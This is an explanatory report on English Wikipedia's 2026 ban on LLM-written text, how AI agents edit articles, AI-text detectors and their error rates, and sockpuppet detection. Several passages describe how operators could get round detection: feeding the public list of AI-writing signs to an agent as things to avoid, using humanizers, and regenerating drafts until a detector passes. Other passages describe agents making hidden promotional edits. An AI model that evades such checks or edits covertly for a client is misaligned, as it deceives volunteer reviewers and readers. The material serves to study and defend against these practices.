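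Under the guideline, editors may not use LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. They may ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, provided they know the source language well enough and follow separate translation guidance.

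Wikipedia narrowed the copyediting exception in its guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) between 22 March and 21 April. The March version allowed suggested "refinements", while the April version, which Bluerasberry and colleagues quote, allowed only "basic copyedits". The April version also lists Grammarly, a writing assistant that many people would not think of as an LLM, alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

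Under the March text, editors who accuse others of using an LLM need more than signs in the style or language to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like one. They should also consider whether the text complies with the core content policies. Information Age notes that the updated policy does not explain in detail how the community will enforce it. In practice, patrollers look for suspicious text, and administrators deal with the people who add it. English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026, the lowest number on record. The ban was still in force in October, when Lebleu discussed what it was failing to stop with IBTimes UK for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

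### How the rules apply to different edits

Several rules may apply to the same edit, depending on who runs the agent and what it does. The table gives the most natural reading of each rule for English Wikipedia.

| Edit | Conflict of interest | Payment disclosure | Bot approval | LLM-text ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's agent adds a paragraph on a subject of no personal interest | No | No | Yes | Yes |
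| A charity volunteer's agent adds a paragraph about the charity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company's agent adds a paragraph about the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee pastes in a chatbot's paragraph about the company | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company's agent deletes sourced criticism of the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The deletion is the most worrying case. An agent that removes a section writes nothing except perhaps an edit summary, so it leaves no LLM prose and does not break the ban on it. Someone must first notice that the section is missing, which took years in AGRA's case, and editors must then rely on the neutrality rule to restore it.

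In the third row, a company's agent breaks several rules at once by adding a paragraph without any disclosure, but editors may not notice any of the breaches. An editor who doesn't know that an agent wrote the paragraph, or that the company runs the agent, sees an ordinary account making an ordinary addition. More rules give administrators more grounds for a block once they know the facts, but don't make the facts easier to establish.

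Following the conflict-of-interest guideline can also lead to a breach of the ban. Under the guideline, a company's agent should propose its changes on the talk page, but if a volunteer copies the proposed text into the article, the article then contains LLM-written prose. The agent could safely point out that a revenue figure is out of date and link to a source, but a person at the company or on Wikipedia's side would have to write anything longer. Other editors may also collapse the request itself if an LLM obviously wrote it.

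### The dispute over the ban

Supporters like the ban because it is simple. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, told Adair that editors had long frowned on LLM text and that it was good to make this official. If an author admits that a paragraph came from an LLM, a reviewer can remove it without checking each sentence against its source. If a full check takes ten minutes and removal takes one, dealing with 60 such paragraphs takes one hour instead of ten hours.

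Wikipedia's essay on large language models bases its argument on an informal social contract under which editors put significant work into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Editors who use LLMs can break that contract without noticing, because a fluent draft looks as if someone has worked on it. Zhou and colleagues' study of editors who used LLMs supports this concern. Song and colleagues summarise its finding as a "paradox of participation", in which LLMs help newcomers attempt difficult tasks but leave them to judge the results before they have learned how.

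Lebleu thinks agents make the imbalance worse. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair, and it can disrupt the site on a much larger scale than a person can, even one using an LLM. Other supporters care more about who writes the encyclopedia than about workload. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages.

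Critics object that the ban punishes people for being honest. Observers of TomWikiAssist's case could conclude that its mistake was admitting it was an AI agent. ForkLog reports that Lebleu, who imposed the block, acknowledged the problem and said editors had been lucky the agent worked openly, because other agents have an incentive to hide what they are when disclosure leads to a ban.

How much a ban on AI text changes an operator's behaviour depends on what the operator stands to lose. Suppose a better article is worth £1,000 to a company, a hidden AI edit has a 70% chance of surviving, and getting caught costs the company £1,200 in embarrassment. Hiding is worth £340 on average (0.7 × £1,000 − 0.3 × £1,200). If editors accepted 40% of declared AI proposals, declaring would be worth £400, so the company would declare. Under a ban, it can't submit the AI text openly. It could pay a person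 £250 to write an honest proposal, but at the same 40% acceptance rate that would be worth only £150, so the company does better by hiding the AI edit.

These invented figures illustrate where the critics are right. The ban drives this company into hiding because it has something to lose if caught and was already close to choosing honesty. An anonymous operator who loses nothing when caught would hide with or without a ban, since hiding is worth £700 to them and declaring is worth only £400. If the chance that a hidden edit survives fell below about 61%, the company would do better to make the honest proposal, so the ban's success depends on editors finding a fair share of the hidden text.

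Defenders can reply that the people who do the most damage were never going to disclose anything. The terms of use have banned undisclosed paid editing since 2014, and agencies kept doing it. Defenders can add that a duty to label AI text would have the same weakness, because an operator who conceals a client will not disclose the model either. An account that discloses nothing can still be blocked, as HermeneuticMind was.

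The stronger objection is that the ban saves reviewers less time than it seems to. They can skip checking the sources when the author admits using an LLM or the text contains unmistakable signs of one. In other cases, the guideline cautions against relying on style, so reviewers still have to do the ten-minute source check that the ban was supposed to spare them. Most text from a careful operator who tells an agent to write plainly will need that check.

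David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes the newsletter Edit History, told Adair that he liked the ban's spirit but did not "think it's strict enough". An operator who gets caught can now claim to have used the LLM only for copyediting, and removing the exceptions would take away that excuse. It would also forbid a careful editor with weak English from having an LLM correct their grammar, although this use adds little risk to the article.

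### Choices on other Wikipedias

Each language edition writes its own rules on LLM text. According to press reports from March 2026, Spanish Wikipedia bans using LLMs to create or expand articles and, unlike English Wikipedia, makes no exceptions for copyediting or translation. Song and colleagues note that German Wikipedia has considered an outright prohibition. Such a rule is simpler than the English one, but patrollers have the same trouble detecting LLM text.

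Korean Wikipedia took the opposite approach. One of its editors built WikiVault with support from the local association, Wikimedia Korea, and released it in April 2025. The tool turns an English article into a Korean one with working links, citations and templates, which the user can correct before publishing. It can also search the web and draft a short new article with sources, which English Wikipedia would now prohibit.

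Song and colleagues published a study of the tool in October 2026. They interviewed ten of the 55 editors who had used it, analysed the edition's edit and page-view records, and compared matched groups to estimate the tool's effect. They recruited interviewees through a public post and personal referrals, so the interviewees may like the tool more than the average editor does. The edit records are stronger evidence because WikiVault's tags show which edits were made with the tool. On other Wikipedias, researchers usually have to guess which text came from an LLM.

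The study found that articles written with WikiVault were substantially longer and attracted more readers. The tool's users also did more reviewing and maintenance afterwards. But they were a small and mostly experienced group, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of strangers, some of them editing for clients, had the same tool.

Translation also carried over English Wikipedia's judgments about what to include and how to describe it. Some Korean editors changed the imported text for that reason, while others worked on local subjects that WikiVault could not easily cover. Promoters could use translation to spread their edits. If Norvane's agent had replaced the fine with an "agreement" in the English article, a Korean editor could import the softer sentence in good faith. The tag would show that WikiVault had produced the Korean text, but not that a company had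 shaped the original.

Song and colleagues attribute the community's ability to manage the tool to its legitimacy (it came from inside the community), limitations (it had a bounded role) and legibility (it left visible traces that editors could discuss). An outside operator's agent has none of these qualities unless the operator chooses to supply them. The Korean example therefore best answers the complaint that honest people have no approved option, since a community can offer them a tool that tags its output. It offers little protection against people who don't use the approved tool.

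### OpenStreetMap's rules on coordination

OpenStreetMap's rules depend more on how mappers organise the work than on who wrote something. Its Automated Edits code of conduct applies when software changes the map without a person examining each change. Anyone planning such an edit must first describe it on a public page and discuss it with the mappers it affects. If they skip these steps, other mappers may undo the whole batch, and the Data Working Group, the volunteers who handle serious disputes, can block the account.

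The OpenStreetMap Foundation's board adopted a second set of rules, the Organised Editing Guidelines, in November 2018. Companies had begun to employ teams of mappers, and volunteers wanted to know who was behind the changes in their area. Under the guidelines, an organisation that coordinates substantial editing should publish its name, a contact, its goals, its data sources and the accounts taking part at least two weeks before work begins, so that local mappers can object. The guidelines do not cover a few friends who go out mapping together.

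These rules cover a case that Wikipedia's rules handle awkwardly. If a marketing firm adds its clients' branches through 40 accounts, each saving a few edits a day, no single account looks like a bot. Under the guidelines, the firm should still register the whole project, whether people or agents make the edits. The rules also place the burden better, because the organiser has to explain the plan before mappers face thousands of changes. If the organiser hasn't done so, mappers can reject an automated batch for that reason alone, without checking every branch.

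OpenStreetMap's rules would be harder to adopt on Wikipedia than they may look. Mappers can often describe a coordinated project precisely, for example as all the branches of one supermarket chain in Austria. An agent told to improve a company's reputation might edit articles on the company's founder, its rivals and a government inquiry, with no obvious plan to put on a public page. The rules also rely on organisers coming forward, and a single flattering description added by a shop owner's agent is too small to count as an organised project.

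### Rules written for agents

English Wikipedia appears not to have adopted any rule specifically for AI agents by early December 2026. The March guideline covers LLM text whether a person or an agent saves it. Greig reported that the Foundation cited only the ordinary bot rules in October.

The existing rules give administrators enough authority to block an agent once they have identified it, but they leave open some practical matters that a rule for agents could settle. Wikipedia could state that an agent needs approval even when an employee confirms each edit with a click, that its edits must stay visible in the list of recent changes, and that its operator must seek approval again after switching models. It could also require the operator to name, in the same place, both the software and whoever benefits from the edits. These requirements would help volunteers deal with operators who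 register, but volunteers would still have to identify unregistered agents from their text and accounts.

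## Detecting AI-written text

When an AI agent edits Wikipedia without registering, volunteers often have little evidence except its text. Some look for habits typical of LLM writing. Others use a classifier, a program that scores how likely it is that an LLM wrote a passage. Both methods find a good deal of AI text, but they also flag text that people wrote.

### Signs that volunteers look for

The volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup keep a Wikipedia advice page called "Signs of AI writing". It lists wording and formatting typical of chatbots, with examples from real articles and drafts. Stock phrases are among the best-known signs. For example, an LLM describing a small railway station might write that it "stands as a testament to" the region's heritage. That sentence also inflates the station's importance, which is another common sign.

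Invented references are stronger evidence than phrasing, because a reviewer can search for a cited book to find out whether it exists, whereas two reviewers may never agree about a phrase. But many bad citations are harder to spot. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French sources, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

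Signs in the text can only make an editor suspect AI use, because people can use the same phrases. LLMs learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia's. The Decoder reports that the volunteers therefore advise looking for a combination of signs before deciding. The next steps are to open the cited sources, look at the author's other recent additions and, if in doubt, ask the author.

Readers vary widely in how well they recognise AI text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained readers in controlled studies typically do little better than chance. The *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of LLMs were right about 90% of the time, and warns editors not to trust their own impressions too much.

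Morgenstern and colleagues also collected the banners that English Wikipedia's editors place on pages they suspect of containing AI text, and found 11,882 between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave a reason for about half of them, and the reasons got shorter over time. In later months, more editors cited only a community noticeboard and named no feature of the text, so the next reviewer had nothing to check.

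The study compared these reasons with a survey of 74 students in Vermont. The students saw neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia's editors saw enthusiasm and a promotional tone as signs. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to text that doesn't suit its setting. The volunteers' list of signs is public, so an operator who wants an agent's text to suit Wikipedia can paste the list into the agent's instructions as things to avoid.

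### What a classifier measures

A classifier gives a passage a score and labels it AI-written if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

The two main kinds of AI-text detector are supervised classifiers, which are trained on passages labelled as human or AI, and zero-shot detectors, which need no such training. Zero-shot detectors measure some property of the text, often how predictable the words are to a language model, because LLMs tend to pick likelier words than people do. Neither kind checks the cited sources or the account that saved the edit.

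Rewriting, unusual formatting, models that the developers never tested and a change of language can all mislead a classifier. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars, a well-known zero-shot detector, caught only 15% of the AI text in a set of non-English passages.

Two versions of the same product can also disagree. Pew Research Center ran two versions of the classifier Pangram on a collection of web pages, and they agreed on 96% of them, largely because most pages were easy cases that neither version flagged. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two versions flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that both flagged a little under half of the pages that at least one flagged. Pew therefore uses the results to track totals over time, not to judge individual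 pages.

### TSM-Bench

Most tests of classifiers have used text that an LLM wrote from a bare request, such as "Write an article about machine learning." Editors usually give an LLM a narrower task and some material to work from. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could recognise text produced this way. Three of the researchers are at King's College London and one is at the Wikimedia Foundation.

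The benchmark contains 152,910 texts and covers four tasks: writing the first paragraph of a new section, continuing a paragraph that a person had begun, summarising an article for its opening section, and rewriting a biased passage neutrally. Six models did each task in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For the two paragraph tasks, the models received retrieved source material and questions about the content. For the other two, they received examples of good work.

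The researchers first tried four detectors as released, on English text from GPT-4o. All four were right more than 93% of the time on articles written from a bare request, but between 47% and 73% of the time on the editing jobs. Guessing would score 50%, because the tests paired each AI text with a human one.

They then tested two supervised classifiers and seven zero-shot detectors, training the classifiers and tuning the detectors' thresholds separately for each job, language and model. The table gives average accuracy in English across the six models.

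| Editing job | Supervised classifiers | Zero-shot detectors | Best zero-shot detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph of a section | 86.8% | 59.0% | 75.6% |
| Continuing a person's paragraph | 85.3% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| Summarising an article | 90.9% | 61.6% | 75.8% |
| Neutralising a sentence | 64.0% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Neutralising a paragraph | 79.7% | 59.3% | 73.8% |

Summaries were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because Wikipedia's opening sections have a distinctive style. Zero-shot detectors did badly on continued paragraphs, which mix human and machine text. All the detectors struggled with single sentences in all three languages. This hardest category would include the sentence in which the fictional Norvane's agent called a fine a "negotiated agreement".

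The supervised classifiers' scores also depend on training on the same task the LLM was doing, which a patroller doesn't know. A classifier trained on English summaries averaged 72.1% when tested on the other tasks. One trained on first paragraphs averaged 60.5%, and the remaining two scored close to chance.

Classifiers performed worst when they were trained on articles that AI wrote from bare requests. They never scored above 73.3% on English editing tasks, partly because they had learned to rely on superficial cues such as the symbols around section headings. A classifier trained on the editing tasks averaged 89.7% across all the English test sets, including news and product reviews. Developers could therefore improve their classifiers by training them on a mixture of realistic tasks.

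The six models are well behind current ones, and Quaremba and colleagues did not test translation or the detector Pangram, which has the best record on Wikipedia. But their main finding probably still holds, because it results from how closely the task requires the LLM to follow existing text. A model asked to neutralise one sentence, for example, chooses few of the words itself.

### What Wiki Education found in its own articles

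Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran the AI detector Pangram on the 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, and none from before ChatGPT's launch. About half the staff then spent a month checking those 178 against their sources, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

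Only 7% of the flagged articles contained invented references, which the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the sources did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Most of the edits the staff later reverted had looked acceptable at first glance. The staff spent far longer cleaning up the text than the writers had probably spent producing it.

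This is good evidence that a Pangram flag was worth following up in this group. It doesn't show how much worse the flagged articles were than the rest, because Wiki Education reports no comparable check of unflagged articles, and students also misread sources without using an LLM. Wiki Education also received Pangram's service as a donation. However, a separate test supports Wiki Education's confidence that Pangram rarely flags human writing. Researchers ran Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without providing the dates, and it rated all of them as human.

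From the second half of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they were made and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, but only 5% triggered an alert there. Pangram also raised false alarms, mostly in bibliographies and outlines, because it handled lists and citations poorly. The staff switched off alerts for those exercises and began sending Pangram only the plain prose.

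According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), when Pangram flags a participant's text, staff now remove it from the live article and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may return, even if AI wrote it. This shifts some of the checking from the reviewer to the contributor and gives a wrongly flagged student a way to get the text restored. It works less well against a promoter such as Norvane, whose agent could quote the company's annual report.

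Pangram's good record here is consistent with the poor results in TSM-Bench, because Wiki Education was mostly looking for whole passages that beginners had pasted from a chatbot, which are closer to the benchmark's easy texts. Wiki Education also says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from participants who learned to disguise their text, for example with a "humanizer" (software that rewrites AI prose to look human).

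### How much of Wikipedia is AI-written

The estimate people usually quote comes from a 2024 study by Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff. They set two detectors' thresholds to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, then ran the detectors on newer articles. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. If the 1% error rate also held for the newer articles, roughly one in five flagged articles was a false alarm. Removing those would lower the estimate, though adding AI-written articles the detectors missed would raise it again.

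Newer figures measure different things. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimated that LLMs had an impact of about 1% in certain categories, counting existing articles as well as new ones. Among Wiki Education's students, the share of contributions that Pangram flagged as AI-written peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by the July 2026 report. Those students were writing for a course and had been told not to use AI text, and most of the flagged passages were in drafts and exercises.

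Morgenstern and colleagues found that editors placed about 190 AI-text banners a month up to November 2025 and about 920 a month from December 2025 to September 2026. This suggests a steep rise in AI-written text, but three people placed 70% of the banners that the researchers could trace to an editor, so the increase may partly reflect how much time those three had.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages across the web contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. In the most central group of sites, which includes Wikimedia's and a few hundred others, the figure was 11.6%. They corrected for each detector's false positives and false negatives, using pages from before 2022 to measure how often it flagged human text. Even so, their estimates for 2019, when hardly anyone was using LLMs to write web pages, ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on the group of sites. An error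 of that size matters little for an estimate of 24%, but it could account for much of an estimate near 5%.

A reasonable guess is that AI text now makes up a larger share of new English articles than in 2024, despite the March 2026 ban. None of these figures covers 2026 or sentences added to existing articles, where promoters are more likely to work.

### How many flags are right

A detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about half the texts it flags. The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers:

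correct share = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *s* is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If *p* is 1%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 1%, then 100 of every 10,000 texts are AI-written, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human-written texts, so only 90 of its 189 flags, or 48%, are correct.

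The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below starts from the same 10,000 texts and changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 of the texts are AI-written | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| The false positive rate is 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Operators disguise their text and the detector catches 30% | 30 | 99 | 23% |
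| The false positive rate is 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The last row roughly shows how an experienced reader who is right 90% of the time would do on randomly chosen pages. Volunteers do better in practice because they start with pages that already look suspicious, which raises *p*. A classifier that scans every edit faces a lower *p*, so it needs a very low false positive rate to be useful.

Disguising AI-written text hurts honest writers as well as reviewers. As operators get better at it, a detector catches fewer of them but flags just as many innocent people, who become a larger share of those flagged. An operator can also run the same detector on each draft and save only one that passes. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent needs ten drafts on average, which costs a dollar at ten cents a draft.

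### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some writers' work more often than others'. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Debora Weber-Wulff and others. The detectors correctly classified 96% of the texts that people had written in English. Accuracy fell to 76% for texts that people had written in other languages and the researchers had machine-translated into English. Detectors have improved since then, but the same problem can arise whenever a writer's English differs from the text that developers trained the detectors on.

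If, hypothetically, people writing in a second language contribute a tenth of all human text, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of their texts but 1% of everyone else's, they receive 36% of the false alarms. Many of them may be the only editors who can read the local sources on their subjects.

Detectors can also wrongly flag fluent writers. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a scholar describes running a paper written without AI through a detector and getting an "unbelievably high" score. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an accused writer can know the score is wrong and have no simple way to prove it.

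Such cases are why English Wikipedia doesn't allow sanctions based on style alone. 林 reports that even a very high classifier score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion, Wikipedia's fastest way to remove a page. Editors need other evidence, such as a reference that doesn't exist, a series of citations that fail when checked, or the author's admission.

A correct flag also doesn't prove that an editor broke a rule, because the ban has exceptions. Reviewers may have to ask how the editor used the LLM. In Wiki Education's experience, small corrections with Grammarly never set off Pangram, but Grammarly's more advanced writing features did. An editor who thinks of both as "using Grammarly" may honestly deny having used AI.

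### How a text was made and whom it serves

Even a perfect classifier would identify only how a text was made. Wikipedia has had machine-made text for most of its history, much of it from volunteers with no commercial motive. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) notes that the first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results, and that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. The editors whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed used LLMs to find sources, fix formatting and polish their prose, and one thought the LLM searched for sources better than he did.

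AI text may still be connected to promotion. Brooks and his co-authors found that the articles their detectors flagged were often self-promotional or took one side in a controversy. But LLMs tend to write in a promotional tone even when they aren't asked to, so the finding doesn't show that promoters created those articles.

Paid editors worked without LLMs for years. If a Norvane employee typed the sentence about a "negotiated agreement" by hand, an accurate classifier would rate it as human. The classifier might rate an honest paragraph about the fine as likely AI-written if a volunteer with weak English had used an LLM to rework it.

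## Detecting paid accounts and accounts run by one operator

A text classifier evaluates one passage at a time. Volunteers can also compare accounts, which is useful because an operator with several clients or one heavily disputed article often uses several accounts. If volunteers show that one operator ran multiple accounts to deceive others, administrators can block all of those accounts without first establishing whether an AI wrote the text or a client paid for it.

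Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy generally expects one account per editor, but it allows a second for purposes such as editing on public computers or hiding a sensitive interest from family and colleagues. It forbids using extra accounts to fake support, get around a block or split up an editing history so that nobody sees the pattern. Investigators therefore have to establish both that the accounts share an operator and that the operator misused them.

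### From complaint to block

Suppose an account softens the sentence about the fine in the article on Norvane, the fictional payments company, and another editor restores the original. A day later, a new account puts the softer sentence back, word for word, in its first edit. Anyone who notices can open a case on Wikipedia's public page for sockpuppet investigations. Under Wikipedia's filing guide, the reporter must link to specific edits that suggest a common operator.

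The investigator Blablubbs writes in *How to file a good SPI* that the best evidence of a shared operator is a habit that is uncommon and easy to verify. Examples include a rare spelling mistake, an odd way of formatting citations, or one account restoring another's edits. A shared opinion proves little, because two accounts that both call European badgers cute may belong to two people who like badgers. The case is much stronger if the second account's first edit supports the first account on the talk page, and the second account then fights to keep the exact phrase the first account added.

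Even strong similarities between accounts can have innocent causes. Five new accounts that start editing the article on photosynthesis probably belong to a school class, and two people with the same first language may make the same mistakes in English. Editors with long histories have worked on so many pages that they overlap with almost everyone.

A clerk, an experienced volunteer who manages the cases, reviews the report. The accounts' behaviour is usually enough to decide the case. If the behaviour is suspicious but inconclusive, or the operator may have other undetected accounts, the clerk can pass the case to a CheckUser, who decides whether to look at the technical data. The policy bars CheckUsers from "fishing", which means searching that data without good cause to suspect a specific account. CheckUsers also refuse requests from accused editors who want a check to prove their innocence.

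The CheckUser grades the link between the accounts as "confirmed", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" or "unrelated", or reports that the data are inconclusive. An administrator then weighs this result alongside the behavioural evidence. According to Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets, a block is a radical step, and an administrator must be very confident of the link before imposing one. If the evidence is good enough, the administrator blocks the sockpuppets indefinitely and decides separately what to do about the main account.

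The CheckUser software can block up to 200 accounts at once by default, but showing that accounts are linked takes much longer. Blablubbs says the backlog of cases is one of the largest administrators face, and warns that a report may wait for days or weeks. A new account can get past semi-protection in four days, so an operator could have a replacement ready before anyone decides the case against the first account.

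### What CheckUsers can see

The CheckUser tool shows which IP addresses an account has used and which accounts have used a given address. MediaWiki's *CheckUser*, a manual page for the software that runs Wikipedia, says the tool can also collect the browser's name and version, the operating system and the device model. The tool omits some very common values, such as a 64-bit processor, because they don't help tell people apart. People using the tool can also search a block of neighbouring addresses. The default limit is 65,536 addresses at a time for IPv4, the older type of IP address.

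The software keeps these data for 90 days by default, and Wikimedia's *Data retention guidelines* require the foundation to delete, aggregate or de-identify automatically collected personal data within the same period. Blablubbs notes that CheckUsers can now sometimes get data on accounts that have not edited for months or even years, perhaps because the tool can record logins as well as edits. The chance of this falls with time. In 2026, when journalists described Web3 Consulting's alleged edits, the network data from 2016 to 2021 should have been long gone, but the page histories remained.

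People outside this small group can now see less about editors than they once could. In 2021 Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* listed some editors' IP addresses among the public information useful in an investigation. Since November 2025, English Wikipedia has shown temporary account names such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of logged-out editors' addresses, as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) report in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*. A researcher could no longer repeat Virgil Griffith's WikiScanner project with new edits.

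Volunteers with a special permission can still see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts. According to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, they may use the addresses only for enforcement, and may not publicly connect an address to a temporary account when they explain a block.

### Why a technical match doesn't settle a case

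Two accounts can share an IP address because their owners share a home, an office or a university network. The sockpuppetry policy advises such editors to declare the connection on their user pages. One operator can also use two unconnected networks, so the policy says that the CheckUser tool can never confirm with certainty that two accounts are unrelated. According to the filing guide, clear behavioural evidence can justify action even if the technical result is "unrelated".

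How much a check adds depends on how often each result occurs with guilty and innocent pairs:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of the result with one operator ÷ chance of the result with two)

Suppose the behavioural evidence makes it 50% likely that one operator runs both Norvane accounts. Assume also that the technical data match for 60% of account pairs run by one operator and 2% of pairs run by two different operators. If the data match, the probability rises to 97%. If they don't, it falls only to 29%.

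If operators hide their connections so well that only 10% of their account pairs match, a match still raises the probability that one operator runs both accounts from 50% to 83%. But in most checks the CheckUser will look at private data and find no match, which lowers the probability only to 48%.

### Matching accounts by their writing

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work, which Mielinytė and Ross (2023) describe as laborious and prone to human error. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) presented an early collection of real cases. Its 623 cases comprised 305 that administrators or CheckUsers had confirmed, 105 they had rejected, and 213 pairs of ordinary editors for comparison. The collection used comments from talk pages, where people write more freely than in articles. In one confirmed case, both accounts left out the space after a full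 stop.

For each pair of editors, the program measured many features of their comments and calculated the differences. A support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two classes, then decided whether one person had written both editors' comments. It achieved an F-measure of 73%, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the program finds). This is a modest result, because nearly half of the cases were real and a program that labelled every pair a match would score about 66% on the sockpuppet cases. The researchers also had to drop about 80 cases because the editors had written nothing on talk pages. A promotional account that avoids discussion would be equally hard to match.

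A program trained on all past cases together may learn what sockpuppets tend to have in common but miss a particular operator's habits, while a single case has too few examples to learn from. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) dealt with this shortage of text in another way, by using thousands of cases to train a program to adapt quickly to a new one.

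The method, called Reptile, copies a shared model and trains the copy briefly on one group of sockpuppets. The program then moves the shared model's internal settings (θ) a fifth of the way towards the copy's (θ′), using the update θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ), and repeats the process with another group. After many rounds, the shared model is a good starting point for learning a new group's habits from a few examples.

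Raszewski and De Kock collected 23,610 investigations, of which 13,549 met their requirements, and kept 1,355 for testing. The model's only inputs were each edit's page title and summary. In each test case, it trained on the group's most active account, then had to identify edits by the group's other accounts. Ordinary editors' edits to the same articles in the same period served as the comparison. This resembles a real investigation more closely than earlier tests, which mixed edits from all of an operator's accounts into the training data.

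| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| Simple classifier using a standard language model | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Their model, trained on the one case only | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Their model, first trained on all past cases merged | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Their model with meta-learning | 69.4% | 70.8% |

Meta-learning found about as many of the sockpuppets' edits as training on the single case, with fewer false alarms. It kept this advantage in groups with only 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits. It did badly with short or empty summaries because many honest editors leave the same ones. About 24% of the edits in the data had no summary, so even a method that classified every written summary correctly would have reached only 82% recall.

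About a third of the edits in the test came from sockpuppets, far more than a patroller would see in recent changes. Judging by its scores, the model wrongly flagged between a sixth and a fifth of ordinary edits. If only 1% of edits came from the sockpuppet group, roughly 4% of the model's flags would be correct. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the method cannot replace human investigators, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts to examine. They did not test it on edits by LLMs.

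Matching accounts by writing style also puts honest editors at risk. A 2022 article in The Signpost compares a person's use of language to a fingerprint, and warns that anyone can analyse Wikipedia's public discussions without access to private data. Raszewski and De Kock did nothing to stop their method from exposing legitimate private accounts, and they note that some people keep separate accounts for their safety when editing on contentious political subjects. Nobody has to approve a program that compares public comments, whereas a CheckUser has to give a reason for looking at an editor's IP address.

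### Classifiers for paid editing

A company may use just one account, so linking accounts won't catch all paid editing. In 2020 Joshi and colleagues at Boise State University worked with an English Wikipedia administrator on a program to detect undisclosed paid editing directly. The Signpost reported that the program looked at accounts and the articles they edited. Paid accounts tended to edit few different articles, and many worked in groups of sockpuppets.

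The group pattern shows up in a network of articles, where the researchers linked two articles whenever the same user had edited both. If one operator's accounts create articles on a dentist, a software firm and a hotel, those articles may be closely linked even though their subjects are unrelated. A reviewer who has found one paid article can follow the links to others, much as volunteers did with Wiki-PR's footnotes.

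The number of pages an account edits is a weaker clue. A new volunteer or a specialist in medieval bridges may also edit only a few pages, and an agent can easily make harmless edits elsewhere to make its account look more varied. The researchers' examples of paid editing also came from accounts that had been caught, so a program trained on them learns the habits of operators who were careless enough to be caught and who worked before agents existed.

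Other researchers have tried to recognise sockpuppets without comparing them to a particular operator. Sakib and Spezzano (2022), in *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, used patterns of activity and the meaning of contributions. Their program reached an F-measure of 82% on a collection that included 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets. But researchers at Wikimedia (2020) had warned that such programs may mostly find abusive accounts that also happen to be sockpuppets. The programs could therefore miss polite promotional accounts, which do little that looks abusive.

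### Searching every pair

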